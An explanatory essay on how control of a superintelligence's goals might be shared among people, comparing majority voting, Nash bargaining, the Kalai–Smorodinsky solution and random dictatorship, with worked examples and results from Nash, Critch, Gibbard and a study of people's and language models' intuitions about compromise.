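# Sharing control of a superintelligence's goals by bargaining, lottery or equal shares

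## What is being shared, and what a bargaining problem is

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task, and so able to shape the long-run future. If people build one to serve everybody, they must decide what it should do when people want different things. Voting is the familiar method, but economists and philosophers have worked out at least three others: striking a bargain, drawing one person's values by lottery, or giving everyone an equal share of the resources. The standard theory of bargaining dates from 1950, while most proposals to apply these ideas to AI date from 2025 and 2026.

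The decision matters because it may be hard to reverse. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) pointed out that the designers would specify the system's original motivations, and that the system might then become too powerful for anyone to stop. Telling it to follow "human values" does not help much. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that the phrase hides disagreement among people, both within and between cultures, about which values should govern their common life. An AI can reflect what most people value and still put heavy burdens on a minority.

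People who have no part in building the system also have a claim. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She shares the risk that the project goes wrong, so fairness requires that she share the benefits if it goes well. This argument supports giving her a share of the benefits, but giving her a say over the system's goals requires a further argument. The two are hard to separate, though, when the goals determine what counts as a benefit.

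The amount at stake is very large. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that civilisation could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, assuming no other civilisation is in the way. The matter and energy that civilisation could ever reach are called reachable resources, or sometimes the lightcone.

### Two meanings of control

Sharing control of a superintelligence's goals can mean two things. People can give it a single set of values to pursue and argue over what those values should be, or they can divide the resources and have it manage each person's share as that person wishes. A single set of values can settle questions that affect everyone, such as whether anybody may create digital minds that suffer. Separate shares leave less to argue about, because someone who wants to build cathedrals doesn't have to persuade a neighbour who wants forests.

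In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, leans toward the second arrangement. He asks whether superintelligence will be held by a few institutions or become a tool that empowers everyone. But access to a tool gives people less than a claim on resources would. If two people have the same software but one has far more energy and land, that person can do far more with it.

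Bostrom and colleagues give a reason for spreading control widely. They think most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. That sounds right for ordinary ambitions, but it is less obvious for someone with a moral cause, who may care what happens in all ten lives.

### Extrapolated volition

Either arrangement needs some account of what a person wants, and stated requests are a poor guide. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but leave him without the diamond. Fred's volition is what he wants in the deeper sense, and extrapolating it means working out what he would want with better knowledge and more time to reflect. Yudkowsky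 proposes that a superintelligence should first do this for all of humanity, working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together. The word "coherent" adds the condition that the system acts where the extrapolated wishes of many people strongly agree.

Extrapolation may reduce disagreement, but it is not guaranteed to remove it, and the idea alone does not specify how to combine the wishes that still conflict. Yudkowsky denies that coherence is a simple majority vote, since a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He gives no formula for weighing strength of preference against numbers of people, only general rules. Agreement and strength of feeling raise coherence, opposition lowers it, and it should take less agreement to prevent something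 than to bring something about. Later in the essay, he treats even these rules as optional features of the starting design.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account in an online reference work on AI alignment, has the system leave alone whatever people do not converge on, such as pizza toppings. This works for pizza but badly when one group wants to fill a galaxy with people and another wants to keep it empty, because leaving the galaxy alone gives the second group what it wants. The page also suggests that if two people want different juices and you can bring only one, you might flip a coin. A reader commenting on the page raises the question of how much weight each person should get. One person might want to count everyone now alive equally, another to weight people by their present influence, and a third to include everyone who has ever lived. The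 commenter sees no option that all of them would naturally settle on.

### The case against voting

A vote would give a definite answer, but John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, objects that if 51% of people want something, it happens, and the other 49% may see nothing of what they value. John wants outcomes to depend on both how many people care about something and how much they care, so that even a very unusual value keeps some place in the future. An ordinary ballot doesn't record how much voters care, so a voter who slightly prefers a policy counts the same as one who would give up almost anything to stop it.

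Arbital uses animal suffering as an example. In a world with a superintelligence, few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objects ought to be able to prevent it. Under majority rule, 51% of people could overrule that group even if they cared little about the issue.

The complaint applies mainly to the plain ballot. Quadratic voting lets a voter buy extra votes on one issue at a rising price, so it does reflect how strongly people care, and John groups it with bargaining theory as an attempt at the same ideal. But counting intensity doesn't always protect a minority. Arbital describes a world in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would choose to own artificial people as slaves, and would gain enough from it to outweigh the strongest objection of the remaining 10%.

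Digital minds would add a difficulty that present elections do not have. Bostrom and colleagues observe that digital minds with votes could multiply by copying, and every copy might vote as the original did. A society would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let voting power go to whoever is able and willing to pay for copies.

A decent reply in defence of voting is that a rich majority can afford to be kind. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of output would pay every human being $40,000 a year. A majority that cared even slightly about other people could then make the losers of the vote very comfortable. But the losers would still have no influence over the other 95%. Someone who wants a good house and a long life may not mind that, but someone who wants as many happy beings as possible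 to exist, or as few suffering beings, will mind a great deal.

### The parts of a bargaining problem

Bargaining theory starts from how much each party cares about the possible outcomes, which a ballot leaves out. A party is a person or group whose preferences count in the decision. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) set out the version that later work builds on. It first represents how much a party values an outcome as a number, called utility.

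The numbers come from choices between gambles. A person's worst outcome gets the number 0 and their best gets 1. An outcome in between has utility 0.7 if the person would find having it for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. Nash shows that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. The utility of a gamble is then the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their chances.

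However, the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If *u* describes a person's preferences, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. We can choose the zero and the unit separately for each person.

Nash's own example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap goods but have no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. If they exchange the two, Bill gains 10 − 2 = 8 and Jack gains 4 − 1 = 3. Worked out in the same way from the values Nash gives, some of the possible deals are these:

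| Deal | Bill's gain | Jack's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0 |
| Book for pen | 8 | 3 |
| Book, whip, ball and bat for pen, toy and knife | 12 | 5 |
| Book, whip, ball and bat for pen and toy | 6 | 7 |
| A coin toss between the last two deals | 9 | 6 |

Each deal can be plotted as a point on a graph, with Bill's gain on the horizontal axis and Jack's on the vertical. The feasible set is all the combinations of utilities that the parties could reach by some agreement. Because they may agree to toss a coin or spin a wheel, the set includes the straight line between any two of its points. The coin toss in the last row lies halfway along such a line, at a point that no swap of these goods can reach without a lottery. The set is therefore a solid shape without dents or holes.

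The dot where the axes meet is the disagreement point, the outcome assumed to follow if the parties reach no agreement. Each party's gain is measured from this point. Here it is easy to find, since Bill and Jack keep what they have if they make no deal. Nash also limited the 1950 paper to situations in which neither person can affect the other without their consent. A project that builds a superintelligence affects everyone, whether or not they consent, and it is much less clear what would happen without an agreement.

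A move up, to the right, or both is a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Going from no trade to book-for-pen is one, and so is going from there to the deal at (12, 5). No Pareto improvement is possible from (12, 5). Moving to (6, 7), for example, helps Jack but hurts Bill. Both points lie on the outer edge of the shape. Rational people should end up somewhere on that edge, and the bargaining problem is to determine where.

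### Why the numbers cannot simply be added

Picking the deal with the largest total makes the choice depend on Jack's unit, which was arbitrary. The deal at (12, 5) adds up to 17 and the deal at (6, 7) to 13, so the first has the larger total. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by ten changes nothing about what Jack prefers, but the totals become 62 and 76, so the second deal now has the larger total. This is why *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* calls the instruction to maximise the sum of everyone's utility poorly defined.

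Adding people's utilities requires a common scale. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes two kinds of comparison that might provide one. Comparing differences means judging whether Bill gains more from a change than Jack does, which is necessary for finding the largest total. Comparing levels means judging whether Bill is better off than Jack, which is necessary for helping the worst-off person first. Utilities derived from a person's preferences between gambles allow neither comparison. Harsanyi notes that some critics doubt such utilities belong in ethics, because in their view they only record a taste for gambling.

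Harsanyi thinks economists have greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. People decide every day which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. The comparison is harder when a group claims to deeply enjoy a kind of abstract art that the observer does not, because there may be no way to tell how much they really enjoy it. Harsanyi is reassured that few public decisions depend on comparisons of that kind, but deciding what to do with the reachable resources seems to. The parties would be religious believers, environmentalists, utilitarians and people who mostly want to be left alone, and each would have to estimate how much the others value their own ideals.

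### One hundred people and one stock of resources

The rules can be compared in a simple case where 100 people must decide how to use a single stock of resources. They fall into three groups, of 60, 30 and 10, and each group wants the stock spent on its own values. Each person's utility is 0 if none of the stock goes to their group's values and 1 if all of it does. The feasible set contains every way of splitting the stock among the three groups' values, and every lottery over such splits.

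Under majority voting, the group of 60 wins and takes everything, so its members each get a utility of 1 and the other 40 people get 0. The majority would still take everything if its members barely cared about the outcome and the other 40 cared about nothing else, or if it had only 51 members.

No Pareto improvement on this outcome is possible, because any change that gives the other forty something takes it from the sixty. The objection to the vote therefore has to rest on fairness, or on what people would accept before they knew which group they would belong to.

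Nash bargaining would choose the use of the stock with the largest Nash product, which is the parties' gains over the disagreement point multiplied together. Random dictatorship would pick one of the hundred people at random and bring about that person's preferred outcome. Equal shares would give each person a hundredth of the stock, to spend, save or trade.

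## Nash bargaining among everyone with a stake

Nash listed a few conditions that a rule for picking deals ought to meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. That rule picks the deal with the largest product of people's gains, which can look arbitrary without the theorem. He assumed two bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes.

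### The four conditions

1. Efficiency: the rule never picks a deal if another deal would give both people more.
2. Symmetry: if the set of possible gains looks the same when the two people swap places, both of them gain the same amount.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks some deal, and other deals then become impossible, it still picks the same deal.
4. Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one person's utility makes no difference to which deal the rule picks.

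Scale invariance follows from Nash's account of utility, in which each person's zero and unit are arbitrary.

Nash used symmetry to express the fact that neither bargainer was the better negotiator. People who want to use his rule to share control of a superintelligence need symmetry to mean that nobody's values deserve extra weight because of who holds them. The mathematics is the same, but equal weight is a moral claim, and Nash gave no argument for it.

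Other theorists have found independence the easiest condition to doubt. Nash defended it by imagining two people who would agree on a certain deal if every option were open. They should be willing to promise in advance not to pursue some of the other options, since they wouldn't choose them anyway, and they would then reach the same deal from the smaller set.

Efficiency, by contrast, need not be assumed. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that Nash's rule still follows if one requires in its place only that the parties gain from the agreement.

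### Why only the product survives

Write *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the two people's utilities at the disagreement point, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ for their utilities under some deal. Among the deals that leave neither person below the disagreement point, Nash's rule picks the one with the largest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

To see why, set each person's zero at the disagreement point, so that their utility equals their gain. Find the deal with the largest product of utilities, and rescale each person's utility so that this deal is at (1, 1). Every other deal now has a product of at most 1. No deal can have a sum above 2. If one did, the parties could hold a lottery with a small chance of that deal and otherwise the deal at (1, 1), and the lottery would have a product above 1.

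The whole feasible set therefore lies on or below the line where the two gains add up to 2. We can draw a square below this line, with one edge along it, that stays the same when the two people are swapped and is large enough to hold every feasible deal. If everything in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require choosing (1, 1), the only point on the outer edge that gives both people the same gain. The real feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so independence requires the same choice there. By scale invariance, the choice in the original units is also the deal with the largest product of gains.

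For Bill and Jack, the product is 60 for the deal at (12, 5), 42 for the deal at (6, 7), and 54 for a coin toss between the two deals, so the rule picks (12, 5). Multiplying Jack's numbers by ten reversed the order of the totals, but the products become 600, 420 and 540, and the rule still picks (12, 5). Nash adds that if the two had money to trade with, and valued it in proportion to the amount, each would make the same profit.

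### Three policies and three rules

Suppose Ana and Ben must choose one of three policies, and both gain nothing if they fail to agree.

| Policy | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Sum | Smaller gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 18 |

Policy A gives the largest total, B is best for the worst-off person, and Nash's rule selects C. Lotteries don't change this, since no mixture of the three policies has a product above 18.

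The product responds to proportional changes in people's gains. Moving from A to C cuts Ana's gain by a third and triples Ben's, so the product doubles. Moving from C to B cuts Ana's gain by another third but raises Ben's by only a third, so the product falls by a ninth. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of people's gains, so an extra unit counts for a lot when someone has gained almost nothing, and each further unit counts for less.

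Tripling all of Ben's numbers doesn't change his preferences, but the totals become 12, 16 and 15, so the largest-total rule switches from A to B. The smaller gains become 3, 4 and 6, so the worst-off rule switches from B to C. The product rule still picks C. To use either of the other rules, Ana and Ben would first have to agree on how a unit of her utility compares with a unit of his.

### More than two parties

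For *n* parties the rule is the same, with one factor for each:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ).

Suppose the hundred people who must divide one stock of resources get nothing without an agreement. If the groups of 60, 30 and 10 receive fractions *x*, *y* and *z* of the stock, the product is *x*⁶⁰ × *y*³⁰ × *z*¹⁰. It is largest when *x* is 0.6, *y* is 0.3 and *z* is 0.1, so each group gets a share in proportion to its size, whereas under majority voting the group of 60 took everything.

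The proof also shows that each party gets at least 1/*n* of the most it could have gained from any deal that left no one else below the disagreement point. After rescaling, the chosen deal gives everyone a gain of 1, and no deal has a total above *n*, so no party could have gained more than *n* from such a deal. With eight billion parties, 1/*n* is a tiny fraction, but people who want the same things do much better than this minimum, as the group of ten does here.

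This can make total utility much smaller than it could be. Suppose a hundred people all want different things, and one of them would get a million times as much from each unit of the stock as anyone else. Nash bargaining still gives that person a hundredth of the stock, and the total comes to about 1% of the maximum. A commenter raised this point under John's 2025 post on Deep Democracy, and John accepted that Nash bargaining and maximizing the total can give very different results. John likes Nash's rule because it gives everyone's values equal weight without anyone having to compare one person's utility with another's. A utilitarian who thinks such comparisons are possible will reasonably call the result wasteful.

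The link between the formula and real negotiation is weaker when many people take part. For two parties, Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself, and the version published in 1953 covers threats. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, observes that the axioms extend to any number of players but that no model of how they would negotiate has become standard. For humanity as a whole, the formula is therefore easier to defend as a standard for an impartial designer than as a forecast of what billions of bargainers would agree to.

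### Deep Democracy

John wants advanced AI to serve a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", meaning that even a tiny change in what anyone cares about could affect the outcome. In the discussion under the post, John names Nash bargaining as a favoured way to do this.

The argument is aimed at people who would like an AI to pursue their own values. They might not try to make this happen, for three reasons. Other, more powerful people may be building the system. Imposing one's values on everyone would be coercive. And if many people tried it, they would race to build AI as fast as possible and destroy a lot of value along the way. Someone moved by any of these reasons needs a second-best aim, and John thinks a process that takes everybody's views into account is a good one.

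John adds that a few possible futures may be astronomically better than all the rest. Someone with unusual moral views might think, for example, that matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible is worth vastly more than anything the majority would build. A vote gives this person practically nothing. A bargain that set aside a thousandth of all resources for producing pleasure would achieve a thousandth of the best possible result, which on this view is an enormous improvement. Such a bargain also protects people who are unsure which moral theory is right, since no single theory would determine how everything is used. But the argument doesn't favour bargaining over every alternative, because someone who is indifferent to risk would value a one-in-a-thousand chance of controlling everything as highly as a guaranteed thousandth of the resources.

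One reader asked how this would work if 1% of people cared about the suffering of wild animals, 49% wanted to spread nature through space, and 50% cared about neither. John suggested having everyone rate the possible outcomes and picking the one whose ratings have the highest product. (Strictly, Nash's rule multiplies gains over the disagreement point, not ratings.) Two groups that want exact opposites have little to trade, but usually some outcomes suit both fairly well, such as spreading nature without animals that can suffer.

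John also recommends a single bargain over everything instead of one for each issue. Suppose one person values getting their way on wild animals at 9 and on pleasure-producing matter at 1, while another has the opposite priorities. Both get 5 if they split each issue evenly, but 9 if each gives way on the issue they care less about. John concedes that a bargain over everything would be very hard to carry out.

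### Does trade already do this?

The main objection in that discussion was that ordinary trade already lets people give up what they care about less for what they care about more, without anyone having to collect the whole population's values or decide how to weigh them. On this view, a central process is worth having only for particular problems. One is that rich people count for much more than poor people in a market, and the direct remedy for that is to redistribute wealth.

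The objector also doubted that anyone would face the decision John describes. AI companies sell models that customers adapt to many tasks, and few customers would want one that kept interrupting its work to pursue a grand moral plan. So there may never be a single system whose goals people have to agree on.

John agreed with much of this. Trade is a good approximation to Deep Democracy, especially if people start out with similar wealth. John is fairly open about the mechanism and sometimes thinks the best one would be a market with a lot of redistribution. But a society needs a common answer to some questions, such as whether the law lets AI systems harm animals, and better ways of combining people's values would help it decide. John expects governments to nationalise or democratise AI only to a limited degree, but thinks they are much more likely to do so if one company gets far ahead of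 the others.

This reply seems right but limited. Ana and Ben could reach A, B or C by trading, depending on what each owned at the start, and trade itself doesn't favour C. Traders can make every Pareto improvement available to them and still end up with a very lopsided result. So the objection is strongest when somebody has already settled who owns what, and nobody has settled who owns the reachable resources.

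### Alignment by agreement

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a broader argument for agreement in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject the idea that AI should maximise humanity's combined preferences, and want AI systems to follow standards that the people affected have negotiated. They call this view contractualist, after the philosophical tradition that grounds moral rules in what people could agree to.

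Much of the case for bargaining is practical. An AI that impartially maximised everyone's satisfaction would need an extraordinarily benevolent developer, but real developers answer to investors and governments. It would also concentrate enormous power, and if the developers slipped in their own values, everyone with a different way of life would suffer. An agreement requires less benevolence, because self-interested parties will keep to it if they all do better inside it than outside. It is also easier to negotiate a limited set of rules than a complete ranking of possible worlds.

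The moral part of the argument is that people will probably never accept one scale for ranking all consequences, but they can still accept the same rules for different reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two accounts of what would make such an agreement fair. The first, which is close to Nash bargaining, requires that everyone gain from a fair starting position and that some condition of symmetry hold. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean toward the second, more demanding account, which requires that the agreement be justified to each person in a way that person could not reasonably reject.

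The paper suggests that when people don't agree, AI systems could follow the rules people *would* agree to, which saves the effort of actual negotiation. Where one person's system hardly affects anyone else, each person can run their own. The danger comes when the systems do affect others, and the hope is that people would then at least negotiate minimum safety standards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are not endorsing Nash bargaining over the goals of a single superintelligence. They want many AI systems with different roles and rules, and they doubt that a single number can capture what even one person values. Some options may be incomparable, meaning that a person neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Nash's theorem requires such a number for each person, and a machine that searched for the largest Nash product over the whole future would be the kind of central planner they distrust.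 Their argument supports seeking terms that everybody has reason to accept, but it gives much less support to Nash's formula.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky alternative

People who accept bargaining still have to choose a solution. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of four axioms also gives a unique solution for two parties. Their set keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaces independence with monotonicity. Roughly, monotonicity means that if new options raise the most one person could get at every level of the other person's gain, the first person should not end up with less.

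Nash's rule can reduce someone's gain even when a new option expands what they could get. Suppose two people can reach gains of (0, 20), (15, 15) and (20, 0), along with lotteries between them. Nash's rule selects (15, 15), which has the largest product of gains, 225. Then (20, 14) also becomes possible. For any given gain to the first person, the second could now get at least as much as before, and usually more. But the rule now selects (20, 14), where the product is 280, so the second person's gain falls from 15 to 14.

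The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution first finds the most each party could gain from any deal that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. It then gives every party the same fraction of its own maximum, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the example just given, each person could gain at most 20 both before and after the change, and each one's gain rises from 15 to about 15.4. Ana could gain at most 9 and Ben at most 4. A lottery with a 90% chance of policy C and a 10% chance of policy A gives them 6.3 and 2.8, which is 70% of each one's maximum.

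Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, Ana's result depends on policy A even though the parties will probably not carry it out. If A became impossible, her maximum would fall to 6 and her gain to about 5.1, whereas Nash's rule would still choose C. Whether it is fair for A to matter depends on whether giving up a wonderful option counts as a concession. Calling it one seems natural when the option was realistic, but less natural when Ana could only have had it by leaving Ben with almost nothing.

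The difference is larger with many parties. Each of the hundred people would like the whole stock spent on their group's values, so each has a maximum of 1. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum, so each group's values get a third of the stock, whether the group has 60 members or 10. A single person with a value that nobody else shared would get a quarter of the stock. John has said that Kalai–Smorodinsky would also be acceptable, but it conflicts with the aim that outcomes should depend on how many people care about something, which Nash's rule meets much better.

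Equal fractions can also be wasteful once there are three parties. Suppose two people compete for one resource, while a third wants something that takes nothing away from them. The two rivals can each get half of their maximum, but limiting the third person to half as well would benefit nobody. An extra rule can fix this by letting anyone gain more if that leaves nobody else worse off.

The choice between the solutions matters even if both are defensible, because people who favour different ones may fail to agree at all. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) lists different notions of fairness and incompatible beliefs among the obstacles to cooperation.

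### When the parties believe different things

A designer might hope to run the bargaining once and then build in the result. Every point on the outer edge of the feasible set has the largest weighted sum of utilities under some choice of weights. If Ben's gain counts 1.8 times as much as Ana's, for example, policies A, B and C score 10.8, 11.2 and 11.4. The parties could use Nash's rule to find C, work out weights that give C the highest score, and build a machine that maximises that weighted sum from then on.

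A theorem of Harsanyi's seems to support this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that if every person and the AI maximise expected utility, and the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, then the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, with fixed weights. But the theorem assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about the world.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows what goes wrong without that assumption. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half, and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensor will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that it will show a green tint. Each knows what the other thinks, and neither wants to change their mind.

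Cutting the cake in half gives each of them 20. Instead, they could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this, and Bob, by his own beliefs, also expects 27. This is in effect a bet, and both prefer it to half a cake. If each person's gain is calculated from their own beliefs, the Nash product rises from 400 to 729.

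A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. If Alice's share of the weight is below a third, it gives Bob the whole cake whatever colour it sees. Between a third and two thirds, it cuts the cake in half, and above two thirds, it gives everything to Alice. At the exact boundaries, it is indifferent between two of these choices. In every case, at least one of the two people expects less than 27.

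Critch proves that an efficient policy has to do two things. It must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and it must shift the parties' priority over time according to how well they predicted what the machine observes. After some observations, a party's priority is

starting weight × the probability that the party gave to those observations.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5 and the cake looks red, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot now counts her utility nine times as much as his and gives her the cake.

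This seems harmless with a cake, but it could be severe over a long future. Suppose two religious communities start with equal weight, and one gives half as much probability as the other to each of ten events that then happen. Its weight falls to about a thousandth of the other's. Both communities welcomed the arrangement at the start because each expected to win, but later members of the losing community might feel differently about a bet their ancestors made.

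Extrapolated volition would reduce the problem, because people who knew more would presumably disagree less about facts. When all the parties share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula holds. A designer who bargains from people's present beliefs will in effect be setting up large bets among them.

The theorem shows how priorities must change, but not where they should start. Critch notes that a policy of serving one party and ignoring the other is also efficient. The theorem also leaves out what each party could get without an agreement. Nash's rule can fill both gaps if the parties have settled on a disagreement point. Critch also assumes that the parties fully know each other's beliefs, which is a strong assumption for two people and a much stronger one for all of humanity.

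### What people choose when asked

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether ordinary people find the product or the sum more appealing. Participants imagined that a local health department wanted advice on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or extra years of life. They then picked the "best compromise".

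In one scenario, the first proposal saves one group $51 a visit and the other two groups $1 each. The second saves the first group $1 and the others $101 each. The third saves every group $51. The second proposal wins if the savings are added, with a total of $203 against $153 for the third, but the third wins if they are multiplied.

The main set of scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101. Moore and colleagues found 162 cases among 19,657 in which the two rules disagree, and used 18 of them. They ran the study with four kinds of visual aid and 102 participants for each. One chart showed the proposals as bars whose total area equals the sum, and another showed them as blocks whose volume equals the product. Guessing at random would match each rule a third of the time.

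| Visual aid | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |
| Area chart | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| Volume chart | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) |
| Both charts | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) |

The preference for the product was strong, even though the area chart should, if anything, have pushed people toward the sum. Participants who saw only numbers may have found the task confusing, since only 42% of them chose the same proposal when both rules favoured it, compared with 64% to 76% of those who saw charts.

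Moore and colleagues gave the same task to language models from 2023 and 2024. When the two rules disagreed, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the proposal with the highest product in 83% to 93% of its answers, depending on the description it received, and never the one with the highest sum. Anthropic's Claude 3 was similar, while the older davinci-002 did no better than chance. But when one proposal had both the highest product and the highest sum, GPT-4 chose it in only 16 to 26 cases out of 40. It could calculate either rule correctly when asked, so something else was probably guiding its idea of a compromise. These models are now well out of date, and the results are weak evidence about how current ones would behave.

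The human results have other explanations too. People were asked for a compromise, and that word prompts them to look for something that gives each group a decent amount. They might have leaned more toward the sum if they had been asked which proposal does the most good. Moore and colleagues also tested a version of the sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. At two mild settings of the penalty, it didn't disagree with the product in any scenario. People may want a large total that isn't too unequally divided, and the experiment can't distinguish that from a preference for Nash's rule.

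The participants were also an unusual group. They were US adults who did paid tasks online, and only 646 of the 3,239 people who tried the qualifying test passed it. The test was mostly about reading charts.

A more basic limit of the experiment, as evidence about sharing control of a superintelligence, is that the groups' benefits came in dollars, minutes, days and years, which anyone can compare between groups. The strongest point in favour of Nash's rule is that it works when such comparisons are impossible, but no participant faced a case where they were. The participants also weren't bargaining for themselves, and every proposal left every group better off. Someone who happily splits savings on medical visits might refuse to share control of the future with people whose plans they consider evil.

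The result also depended on the starting point. If the three groups measured their savings against a starting point where every visit cost $100 more, the proposal with two savings of $101 would give gains of $101, $201 and $201, and the equal proposal would give each group $151. The product of the gains is about 4.1 million for the first proposal and 3.4 million for the second, so Nash's rule would now select the first, as maximizing the sum does.

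## Choosing one person's values by lottery

Under random dictatorship, a fair draw picks one party, and the superintelligence brings about the outcome that party likes best. Unlike Nash's rule, this lottery doesn't require a disagreement point or a number for how much each party values every outcome.

Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defends the same procedure as a form of democracy and calls it lottery voting. Everyone casts a vote, and the group picks one at random and follows it. Saunders argues that people who believe in democracy and equality still need some further reason to prefer majority rule, but doesn't claim that lottery voting is always the best way to decide.

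### What the winner decides

In the simplest version, every person has one ticket. If the parties are groups, each group needs one ticket per member, or a group could improve its chances by splitting in two. If groups of 60, 30 and 10 people draw lots for one stock of resources, their chances of taking all of it are 60%, 30% and 10%.

The winner could govern directly, state a wish, or have the machine work out their extrapolated volition. Extrapolation seems safer than a wish, since nobody could quickly write a good plan for 10^18 stars. The designers can leave everything to the winner or rule out some outcomes before the draw.

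### Why nobody gains by lying

Suppose Ana and Ben ask a machine to apply Nash's rule to their three policies, and the machine relies on the numbers they report. Ben values C at 3 but reports 2.

| Policy | Ana's gain | Ben's true gain | Ben's report | True product | Reported product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 12 |

The machine now picks B instead of C, so Ben gets 4 instead of 3 and Ana gets 4 instead of 6. This assumes that the machine must choose a single policy. If it can also use lotteries, it picks B with probability 11/15 and A with probability 4/15. Ben then expects 3.2, which is still more than he would get by telling the truth.

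Under random dictatorship, Ben names his favourite policy. His ballot has no effect if the draw picks Ana, and if it picks him, he gets whatever he named, so naming anything except his real favourite can only hurt him. Exaggerating doesn't help, because the ballot doesn't record how strongly he feels and nothing he writes changes his chance of being picked.

This advantage matters only if the machine has to rely on what people say they want. A superintelligence that could work out Ben's preferences from other evidence wouldn't be fooled by the false 2.

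### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out which other procedures never reward lying. In his setting, a group must adopt exactly one option from a finite list. Each voter ranks all the options without ties, and a "decision scheme" turns the rankings into a probability for each option. A scheme is strategy-proof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever their utilities are and however the others vote.

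The theorem uses four more terms:

- A scheme is unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the result.
- It is duple if only two fixed options can ever win.
- It is localised if a voter who reorders their ranking, but keeps the same set of options at the top, never changes the total probability of that set.
- It is non-perverse if moving an option up a ballot never lowers its probability.

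Gibbard proved that a decision scheme is strategy-proof if and only if it is a probability mixture of schemes that are each localised, non-perverse, and either unilateral or duple. A probability mixture selects one of these schemes at random, with fixed odds. One example is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody has a reason to lie, but everybody may hate both options.

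A corollary, which Gibbard credits to Sonnenschein, excludes such cases. It applies when there are at least three options and the scheme never gives any chance to an option that every voter ranks below the same other option. If such a scheme is strategy-proof, it must be a mixture of dictatorships, in which each voter has a fixed chance of being the dictator and the dictator's top option wins. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) adds that the only such mixture that treats all voters equally gives each of them the same chance.

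Gibbard presented this result as bad news and called the surviving schemes "grossly defective" ways of making community decisions. A supporter of the lottery can accept the mathematics but count it in the lottery's favor, because no other rule offers honesty, equal treatment and this minimal kind of efficiency.

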